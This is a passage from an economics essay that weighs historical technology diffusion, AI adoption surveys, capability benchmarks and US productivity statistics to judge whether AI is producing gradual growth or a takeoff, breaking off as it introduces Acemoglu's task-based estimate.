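In 2013, the economist Chad Syverson compared labour productivity growth in the two eras. In the era of electricity and the internal combustion engine, he found that growth was slow for about 25 years from 1890, then surged from 1915 to 1924. In the computer era, growth was similarly slow from 1970, then surged from 1995 to 2004. Growth slowed after both surges. In the earlier era it surged again from 1932 to 1940, and Syverson used this to argue that the slowdown after 2004 did not prove that the computer revolution was over.

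Two eras are too few to establish a rule. In 1999, in the middle of the computer surge, David and Wright thought history could justify patience with computers but could not show that a surge had to come, or when it would. The path of a technology depends on private and public decisions that nobody has made yet.

The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. The surge from electricity came almost 40 years after the first electric drive in a factory, but only about five years after the fall in utility prices. For computers, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives a delay of about fifty years from the invention of the transistor and the basics of computer design. Counting from the IBM personal computer of 1981 gives 14. Anyone who forecasts AI's effect by adding the historical delay to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 has to choose among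 these numbers, and the history gives no obvious reason to prefer one.

Some economic historians doubt that there was much of a productivity paradox. Nicholas Crafts compared steam in Britain, electricity in the United States and information technology using the same kind of growth accounting as Oliner and Sichel. He found that information technology had already made a relatively large contribution before 1995, and concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. On his account, the early gains from a new technology are hard to see because they are small, so no special theory of delay is needed.

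Others question how much credit electricity deserves. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents from the 1920s in "Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?" (2004). They found that electrical patents were broader and more original than others when granted, but that later inventors cited them less often and in a narrower range of fields. Citations are an imperfect measure because they miss unpatented changes, such as rearranging the machines in a factory. Alexander Field argues that technical progress was fastest in the 1930s, when it also spread well beyond manufacturing. An explanation centred on factory motors does not account for that pattern.

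These objections weaken the claim that every major technology goes through decades of waiting followed by a surge, but they do not support predictions of explosive growth. If the effects were earlier and smaller than David thought, the historical record contains even less that resembles a takeoff.

### Would AI have to wait for the same things?

Several causes delayed the gains from electrification, and AI would not weaken all of them equally. Old equipment should cause less delay in office work, where people can use AI on their existing computers, than in factories, warehouses and hospitals, where getting the full benefit may require robots or new buildings. An AI system can draw up a better floor plan in minutes, but the firm still has to decide whether to abandon its existing layout.

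AI also has an advantage in availability and price. A small manufacturer in 1905 often could not buy utility power at all, while a small firm today can subscribe to the same AI models as a large one. The cost of using these models should keep falling if hardware keeps improving as it has. Baily and colleagues compare two graphics chips, the type that does most AI computation, and find that the price of a given amount of computation fell 24 percent a year from 2007 to 2024. They warn that heavy use could still run into a shortage of data centres or electricity.

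AI might differ most from earlier technologies in redesign, because it may be able to do some of the work of reorganising a business around AI, whereas people had to plan the factories that used electric motors. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily and colleagues describe coding agents that read and change a program's files themselves, while earlier tools only suggested lines of code. An agent that can rewrite a company's software could do work that used to take teams of consultants years.

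How much time this would save depends on whether factories lacked ideas. Electrification suggests they often did not. The engineer H. C. Spaulding described group drive in 1891, and Duncan called for redesigned machine tools in 1904. Manufacturers knew by 1901 that unit drive could raise output by a fifth or more, but they took about two more decades to adopt it widely. Better advice would not have made a usable building obsolete or brought cheap power to a town without it.

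On the other hand, a firm that knows the general idea still needs a plan for its own factory. Detroit Edison sent engineers to its customers because each site needed its own solution, and engineers were scarce. AI could make that kind of detailed help cheap, but firms would still have to agree on who loses authority or a job, and regulation could also slow them down.

New firms might avoid some of these problems, as new factories did. Baily and colleagues cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who found that earlier forms of machine learning spread first among companies that had been digital from their founding. Such companies had little to reorganise. If firms built around AI can take customers from older rivals, productivity can rise before every old firm changes. How fast that happens would depend on competition and how easily new firms can enter a market, and entry is much easier in software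 than in electricity supply or hospital care.

The delay could therefore be much shorter for AI than for electricity in work done on computers, though the difference would be smaller in other work. A shorter delay would also make gradual diffusion harder to recognise. A technology that eventually raises output per hour by 30 percent adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth if the gain takes 30 years to arrive, and about 5.4 points if it takes five years.

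An economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year would then grow by more than 7 percent a year for five years, which could easily look like the start of a slow takeoff. Growth would return to 2 percent once the gain was complete. Christiano's test would still classify this correctly, since output would rise by only about 43 percent over the five years. But an observer in the second or third year would not know whether growth would rise further.

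### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues sort inventions by how long they keep raising growth. Their example of a one-time gain is the light bulb. Better light made workers more productive and reduced accidents, but once every workplace had electric lighting, the direct benefit stopped growing, so productivity stayed higher but its growth rate returned to normal. If such an invention raises output per hour by 10 percent and takes 20 years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

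The dynamo is an example of a general purpose technology. It led people to invent other things, such as the new factory layouts, and each of these produced its own temporary gain. The dynamo also became cheaper and better, so firms found new uses for it. Growth stays higher for longer because the gains overlap, though it may rise and fall if the gains from one set of inventions fade before the next set has spread.

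The microscope is an example of an invention that improves research. It helped scientists make discoveries in many fields, and those discoveries led to products unrelated to microscopes. Baily and colleagues expect such an invention to produce a sustained increase in productivity growth, because it makes every later invention easier to find.

Whether the increase lasts depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a common model, the growth rate of productivity equals s × R / A^β, where R is the number of researchers, s is how effective their tools make them, and A is the current level of productivity. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as A rises. If β is zero, a tool that doubles s doubles the growth rate permanently. If β is 1 and the number of researchers grows steadily, the growth rate doubles at first and then gradually returns to its earlier level,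 and productivity ends up twice as high as it would have been. In that case, a single research tool like the microscope would raise productivity in the same way as a product like the light bulb, though by more and over a longer time, and growth would stay high only if research tools kept improving.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their best evidence that it is a dynamo is its continuing improvement. Through 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. Generative AI has also led to other products, including coding assistants and software for robots. They consider wide adoption the hardest condition to show, since in 2025 few firms outside large corporations used AI to produce goods or services. An OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, also found that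 generative AI appears to have the main traits of a general purpose technology and that productivity gains may take time.

Baily and colleagues have more indirect evidence that AI aids research, as the microscope did. Scientists sent Anthropic's AI system Claude about seven times as many requests as expected from their share of employment, but scientific discovery tasks made up only 0.9 percent of all requests. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned using AI in research on investor calls. AI patents also rose sharply, but most of that increase came by 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, and these patents are better evidence that people are inventing AI than that AI is helping them invent. In 2025 Baily and colleagues still lacked credible measurements of how much generative AI speeds up science. They had cited one study of materials research in an early draft but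 removed it after the author's university questioned the work.

They also warn that a real gain from generative AI might not raise the growth rate. Machine learning and other digital technologies already contribute to growth, and their effect may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before growth could rise above its recent trend. Flat productivity growth could mean that generative AI has done little, or that it has kept growth from falling.

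The three patterns are hard to tell apart early on. A light bulb and a dynamo can raise productivity by the same amount while their first uses spread. The difference appears only later, when growth from the light bulb fades and growth from the dynamo continues with new applications. A microscope may take longer to affect output, because someone has to turn each discovery into a product and persuade others to use it.

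None of the three examples produced explosive growth. Unlike a microscope, which cannot design a better microscope, AI might improve the AI that does research. In the model above, s would then rise as research progressed, and if it rose faster than new ideas became harder to find, growth would keep accelerating. Baily and colleagues do not address when AI might match people at every task, because they think such forecasts have been unreliable and that a technology can be possible long before it is worth using. They therefore classify the forms that gradual diffusion could take, without estimating how likely a takeoff is.

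## How fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

AI can't raise output until people use it. The delay between a technology's invention and its intensive use has three stages. First, someone in a country starts using it. Next, it spreads from the first users to most of the people or firms that could benefit. Finally, its users give it a large share of their work. In American factories, electric motors took about four decades to go from first use to intensive use.

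AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. It arrived quickly because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. The amount of work people give it matters more for takeoff than how fast it spreads, and that amount is still small.

### The S-shaped curve

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn. The share of land planted with it rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. A common formula for this S-shaped curve is

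share of users = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where C is the ceiling, r is the speed and m is the date at which the share reaches half of C. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.4/r years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes two kinds of explanation for the shape of the adoption curve. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption speeds up until few non-users remain. Or firms may differ in how much they would gain, so some adopt long before others.

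The S-shaped curve counts users, so a house with one electric lamp counts as much as a house full of appliances. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also measured how heavily people used each technology, and found that the S-shape did not fit this measure. The share of users cannot exceed 100 percent, but use can keep rising long after everyone has adopted a technology.

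### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to arrive in 166 countries. They inferred each arrival date from how the technology's use grew in that country. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

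On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). The lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. The individual estimates are rough, and Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of them for placing adoption more than ten years before the invention.

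Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies. The table shows some of their average lags.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

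Adoption lags have clearly shortened, with exceptions such as solar power, but the newest figures exaggerate the change. The 4G figure is based on how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The data also end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years, and recent technologies that are slow to arrive are left out of the comparison.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. In Fink and colleagues' data, the internet took only six years to arrive in the average country, yet average use was less than half the level in advanced economies. Firms within one country could diverge in the same way, with nearly all of them using AI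 but a few accounting for most of the use.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that Americans adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. Equitable Growth's later summary of the same survey puts the figure at 45 percent. The comparison favours AI because early PC users had to buy a computer, while most people could open ChatGPT on a device they already had.

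Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It found that 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

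Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results since then. The share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, which Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

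It is hard to tell from these figures where adoption will stop, because S-shaped curves with ceilings of 100 percent and 50 percent fit the data so far equally well. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the curve through the November and October figures reaches 50 percent around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in 2033. If the ceiling is 50 percent, it reaches 41 percent at the end of 2028 and then levels off.

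Short-term changes can mislead too. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the Census data showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Under the broader question, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October. Firms' plans have become a better guide. Late in 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about 21 percent did, according to TechInformed's summary of a government working paper.

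Bick, Blandin and Deming have continued to survey workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but only 12 percent used it daily. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the same survey, the time saved rose from 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later, based on workers' own estimates of how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

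Executives also describe wide but light use. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89 percent saw no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American financial executives about AI spending. The median firm with under 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $258, little more than a dollar per working day. More than half of the spending went on subscriptions, services and training.

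Stanford's Adoption Monitor, which collects several of these surveys, shows mostly upward trends, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports a reversal in some recent surveys of workplace use.

### Why the surveys disagree

The American results range from 2 percent to 78 percent, depending on what researchers count.

| What the figure counts | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
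| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | October 2026 |
| Workers at such firms, as a share of all workers | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use it daily | 12% | November 2025 |
| Work hours that generative AI saves | 2% | early 2026 |

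Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit counted, such as firms or workers, explain most of the disagreement. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI more, so counting workers instead of firms raises the measured rate of AI use. But counting workers can't explain the whole gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, makes the same adjustment within the Bureau's own survey, and the figure rises only from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the executives' 78 percent.

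The rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as using AI. Someone filling in the Census form may leave out occasional use of a chatbot, and about a tenth of respondents do not know whether their firm uses AI. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses it.

Figures from private companies need similar care. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of American businesses in data from Ramp, a payment company, paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), apparently using the same data, describes this as more than half of all businesses. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample, and the Census Bureau found that only about a quarter of firms used AI at all.

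Even perfect surveys of AI use would produce different figures depending on whether they measured the share of firms using AI, the hours of use or the share of tasks delegated. In a firm of 100 people, for example, 40 might use AI for five hours of a 40-hour week. The firm counts as an adopter, 40 percent of its workers are users, and AI assists with 5 percent of its hours. If the assisted work would have taken each user seven hours without AI, the firm saves about 2 percent of its time. It may have delegated no tasks at all, if a person still directs each one.

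Surveys of workers can miss the kind of AI use that would matter most in a takeoff. If three people supervise AI agents that do work which once needed fifty, only three workers would report using AI, even though the firm has delegated far more than three people's work to it.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace their work.

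### The gap between capability and use

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes much closer to measuring delegation. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17 to 25 percent.

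Part of this gap is due to timing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after the latest Census figures, and its results put two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent. The index also leaves out most of what a nurse or a shop manager does, because it covers self-contained projects on a computer.

A task that AI can do may still not be worth delegating to it. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that firms must also pay to integrate AI into their own systems and to run it. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $50 and checking the result costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway.

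| AI success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,125 |
| 21% | $940 |
| 41.3% | $737 |

At the 2025 success rate, trying AI first wastes money. At a 21 percent success rate it saves a little, perhaps too little to justify changing how the firm works, and at 41 percent it cuts costs by more than a quarter. Delegation could therefore stay rare through years of progress and then rise quickly, if firms are willing to reorganise.

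AI's capabilities also explain only part of who uses it now. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared workers' reported use with scores for how exposed each task is to AI. The scores accounted for some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of them.

The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for can widen even when adoption is not slowing. If firms always put a new ability to use two years after it appears, the gap widens whenever capability speeds up. Measuring the delay in years is more informative, as Fink and colleagues do when they ask how long ago the United States used a technology as much as another country does today. For AI, the delay would run from when a model could first do a kind of work to when most firms had it do that work. Nobody yet publishes such a series, which would require surveys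 to ask about delegated tasks.

If the delay between AI capability and adoption stays long while capability rises, the evidence counts against a slow takeoff in the near future. It does little to distinguish gradual diffusion from a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption of even very capable AI, so a long delay fits gradual diffusion. It also fits a fast takeoff in which AI companies use their best systems mainly for their own research, or in which the barriers to wider use fall all at once. If the barriers did fall all at once, the unused capability would make the eventual change larger.

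If the gap between AI capability and use closes because capability stalls and firms catch up, gradual diffusion becomes more likely. If it closes because use deepens while capability keeps rising, a slow takeoff becomes more likely, though gradual diffusion with an unusually short delay would look the same for the first few years.

A slow takeoff requires the time AI saves workers to grow much faster than it has so far. If workers turn all of that time into extra output, the rise in the share of work hours saved from 1.6 to 2.2 percent added about half a percentage point to output in a year. To raise annual growth from 3 percent to 19 percent, which would double output in four years, that share would have to jump from 2 percent to about 15 percent in one year and keep climbing for three more.

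Use would also have to deepen in many occupations. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* data show that the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9 percent in spring 2025 to 10.1 percent a year later. The share rose from 2.7 to 8.2 percent in administrative, support and waste services, but stayed at 0.8 percent among cleaning and maintenance workers. The numbers swing widely from quarter to quarter, so a single year's rise is weak evidence. Several more quarters of such growth across most office occupations would be stronger evidence.

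AI spending can be used to check these reports, because a firm that delegates whole jobs to AI has to pay for the computation even if no worker is left to answer a survey. Spending would be much more likely to grow from a dollar per employee per day to tens of dollars, across many industries, in a slow takeoff than under decades of gradual diffusion. It is a less reliable measure if AI becomes so cheap that firms gain far more than they pay, or if firms pay for subscriptions that hardly anyone uses.

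## What productivity statistics can detect, and how soon

If AI saves workers time or takes over their tasks, output per hour worked should rise. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes this figure about five weeks after each quarter ends. Quarterly growth swings by a couple of percentage points for reasons unrelated to technology. Economists could therefore detect very rapid growth almost at once, but could need six years or more to confirm an extra percentage point of growth a year.

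### Capital, skills and total factor productivity

Labour productivity grows when workers have more capital, when the workforce becomes more skilled, or when total factor productivity (TFP) rises:

growth in output per hour = s_K × growth in capital per hour + s_L × growth in labour composition + growth in TFP

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of total costs that go to capital and labour. Labour composition is an index of the mix of workers by age, education and sex. The Bureau weights each group by its wages, so the index rises when hours shift towards better-paid groups.

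The table shows annual growth rates for American businesses outside farming. In 2025 capital per hour grew by 2.3 percent and labour composition by 0.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital's share of costs was roughly 0.4 and labour's 0.6, so they contributed 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in labour productivity. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) made up the remaining 0.8 points, after rounding.

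| Period | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.3 points |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.4 points |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9 points |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 points |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4 points |

AI can affect all three parts. AI servers add to capital per hour, and TFP rises only if firms get more from AI than it costs to provide. If AI mainly replaces junior staff, the remaining workers are better paid on average, so labour composition rises. Composition rose similarly in the pandemic, by 2.8 percent in 2020 as less skilled workers lost their jobs, then fell by 0.8 percent the next year.

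Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes economies of scale, movement of resources between firms, and measurement error. The first estimate for each year is especially rough. The Bureau initially divides capital into six broad types instead of the usual 90, so it cannot separate AI chips from longer-lived equipment. Because chips lose value quickly, they have to earn more each year per dollar invested. A shift towards them could make the first estimate of capital's contribution too low and the estimate of TFP too high.

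Labour productivity is a safer indicator of a takeoff than total factor productivity (TFP), because a takeoff could happen without raising TFP. In Erdil and Besiroglu's scenario of explosive growth, TFP stays constant, but output per human hour would still rise sharply. TFP is more useful for judging whether AI produces more than it costs.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts AI may have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise its data. This work takes up paid hours and produces benefits for years, so it is a kind of investment, but statisticians count little of it as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that measured productivity can therefore fall below its true level while firms reorganise, then rise faster than true productivity once the investment pays off. A graph of the error over time dips and then climbs, roughly like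 a J.

A simplified version of the algebra shows why. Let N be the unmeasured investment in reorganisation and H the stock of useful changes that it has built up. If hours and ordinary capital stay constant, and N is a small share n of total output, then

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth + s_H × g_H − n × g_N

where s_H is the share of output that comes from the reorganisation, and g_H and g_N are the growth rates of H and N. The last term, n × g_N, is the yearly increase in unmeasured investment as a share of output. It is large when a technology is new and firms are expanding their efforts. Later the investment levels off while its benefits continue to grow, so measured growth is too high. The error depends on how fast the investment is growing. Firms that spent the same amount on reorganisation every year would lower the measured level of productivity without lowering its growth rate.

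Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and equipment produces 100 units a year. Firms then divert some workers to reorganisation for three years, and each unit of reorganisation yields 0.2 units of extra output a year, starting the following year.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Extra output from past investment | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
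| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 92.8 | −3.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 103.2 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.2 | 103.2 | 0% |

Output ends up only 3.2 percent higher, but measured growth reaches 6 percent in the third year. An observer could easily mistake the rebound for the start of a slow takeoff, although most of it comes from workers returning to their usual jobs.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock prices to estimate the size of the effect in the real economy. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded assets. After this adjustment, TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. Official statistics would then have understated TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. The effect of AI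 was small but growing. Stock prices are an imperfect guide because a high valuation can also reflect monopoly power or excessive optimism.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, Syverson (2022) contrasted rapid progress in image recognition and protein folding with weak productivity growth. That growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. The J-curve could explain part of this gap, but it can also be used to excuse any technology with disappointing results unless there is separate evidence that firms are making the unmeasured investment.

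The J-curve could not hide a slow takeoff for long. If true output doubled in four years while measured output grew by 3 percent a year, unmeasured investment would have to reach about 44 percent of true output by the fourth year. Firms would then be devoting nearly half of output to reorganisation, which would be obvious from other signs. An extra percentage point of growth would be much easier to hide, because unmeasured investment would have to rise by only about 1 percent of output each year.

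### The latest American figures

In the third quarter of 2026, labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), meaning it would grow 3.6 percent in a year if that quarter's pace continued. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), the same as the average since 1947.

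TFP has been weaker. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly *Total Factor Productivity* series shows that it grew 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. But TFP also rises when firms run their machines for longer or people work harder in each hour. Adjusted for these changes in utilisation, TFP fell 0.4 percent over the same period. The adjusted series is volatile. At annual rates, it rose 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

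The Bureau also revises its figures as better data arrive. Its *Productivity and Costs* release of January 2026 put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9 percent. The March release raised this to 5.2 percent because people had worked fewer hours than the Bureau first estimated. The estimate of year-over-year growth for that quarter rose by more, from 1.9 to 2.4 percent, because the Bureau also revised earlier quarters.

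Later revisions went in both directions. The March release put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, but the *Productivity and Costs* release of August 2026 shows 1.6 percent. The Bureau initially reported 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026, then lowered it to 0.3 percent, a larger cut than economists had expected, according to Quartz (2026). By August the estimate was back at 0.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also raised its estimate of annual private business TFP growth in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and the March 2026 report raised it again to 1.6 percent. Revisions of a few tenths of a point would hardly matter in a takeoff, but they are several times as large as the annual effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

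### How long detection takes

The time needed to detect a change in productivity growth depends on the size of the change and on how much growth varies from quarter to quarter. From 2023 to 2025, annualized quarterly growth had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Suppose an observer wants only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the trend has not changed, and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise. The number of quarters needed is approximately

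quarters = (2.49 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the rise in the trend, both in percentage points at annual rates. The number 2.49 follows from the two chosen probabilities. Halving the size of the change makes detection take four times as long. The table also gives the result for a standard deviation of 3 points, in case the coming years include a recession or another large disruption.

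| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed if σ = 2 | Quarters needed if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99 | 223 |
| 1 point | 25 | 56 |
| 2 points | 7 | 14 |
| 3 points | 3 | 7 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

A one-point rise therefore takes about six years to detect in calm conditions and 14 years in rougher ones, while a ten-point rise shows in a single quarter. The calculation understates the time needed to detect small changes because it assumes the observer already knows the old trend. Estimating that trend from the 48 quarters of the 2007–2019 business cycle would add error. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this would double the time to detect a one-point rise to about 51 quarters, or 13 years. Quarters are also not independent. A boom can raise productivity for several quarters in a row, which makes a temporary change look permanent.

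It is easier to detect that productivity growth has changed than to detect a takeoff. If the trend is 1.5 percent, a single quarter of growth above 4.8 percent triggers the alarm. This happened twice between 2023 and 2025, most recently in the third quarter of 2025, when growth was 5.2 percent. If quarterly growth is normally distributed around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reading of 5.2 percent is about 26 times as probable under the old trend as under one ten points higher. That quarter was therefore strong evidence that explosive growth had not begun, although it was also weak evidence of a modest improvement.

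Over the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity growth averaged about 2.6 percent. If the trend were still the 1.5 percent of 2007–2019, chance would produce an average that high only about 2 percent of the time. But the gap between 2.6 percent and the 2.1 percent average since 1947 is well within ordinary variation. Starting in 2023 also makes growth look better, because productivity had fallen by 1.5 percent in 2022. From the end of 2019 to mid-2026, productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year, the same as the long-term average.

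The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a more flexible method, a statistical model which assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the probability of being in each. For the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP. Neither estimate includes the weak TFP figures from early 2026. With data only up to 1997, the model's results were also inconclusive about the surge that had begun in the mid-1990s. Economists at the time had less accurate data than the model, which used figures that statistical agencies had since revised.

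### Whether AI already contributes

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had become visible. New data showed that the United States had created far fewer jobs in 2025 than earlier estimates suggested, while output had kept growing. He put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7 percent, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and thought the economy was moving into the rising part of the J-curve. The Bureau's March release supported him on the labour data, revising down its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 without changing those for output. But it put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent.

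The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) also finds a revival in productivity, with trend growth of 2.5 percent in early 2026, the strongest since the computer surge. It is more cautious about attributing this growth to AI, because AI use was still limited and, outside the technology sector, only a few large firms showed early signs of benefit.

Sceptics accept that labour productivity has grown faster but attribute most of the increase to causes other than AI. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, calculated that output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. More investment and higher utilisation account for around 0.6 points of the increase, while total factor productivity growth rose only from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Li also found that industries that adopted AI faster did not generally contribute more to productivity growth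 than they had before the pandemic.

Another explanation, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the economist Michael Gapen, is that firms kept up output while hiring fewer workers, helped by spending from wealthier households. Households earning over $150,000 made 43 percent of new car purchases, up from 30 percent five years earlier. If companies are getting by with fewer staff because they are uncertain about the economy, productivity can rise for a while without any new technology.

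The role of investment weakens Brynjolfsson's case less than it may appear, because some of the investment is in AI. Hiring Lab argues that capital spending, including on AI, supported labour productivity in 2025. Better tools make workers more productive, but TFP growth would be the sign that the tools are worth more than they cost, and it fell by almost half that year.

Weak recent TFP figures are also the main difficulty for the claim that the economy has entered the rising part of the J-curve, where benefits from past reorganisation should push measured TFP growth above its true rate. Brynjolfsson could reply that AI agents have set off a new round of unmeasured investment, which would again hold down measured TFP. That may be right, but without a separate measure of this investment, the J-curve would fit both strong and weak figures.

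The timing also counts against a large role for AI. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 5 percent in the third quarter of 2023, when the Census Bureau found that fewer than 4 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI use has more than doubled since then, while year-over-year productivity growth has fallen from 3.5 percent at the end of 2023 to 2.1 percent. AI cannot explain most of a pickup that began before its use was common, though other influences could have hidden a growing contribution from it.

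A modest contribution from AI is still plausible. The worker surveys described earlier imply that AI could have added about half a point to output in the year to early 2026, if workers used all the time they saved to do more work. Detecting a lasting half-point rise would take about 25 years even in calm conditions. National productivity figures therefore cannot show whether AI adds half a point or nothing, and both sides need other evidence about where the growth came from.

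### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated AI's effect from individual tasks instead of looking for it in national data. He used a result called Hulten's theorem, which applies to small improvements in an efficient economy:

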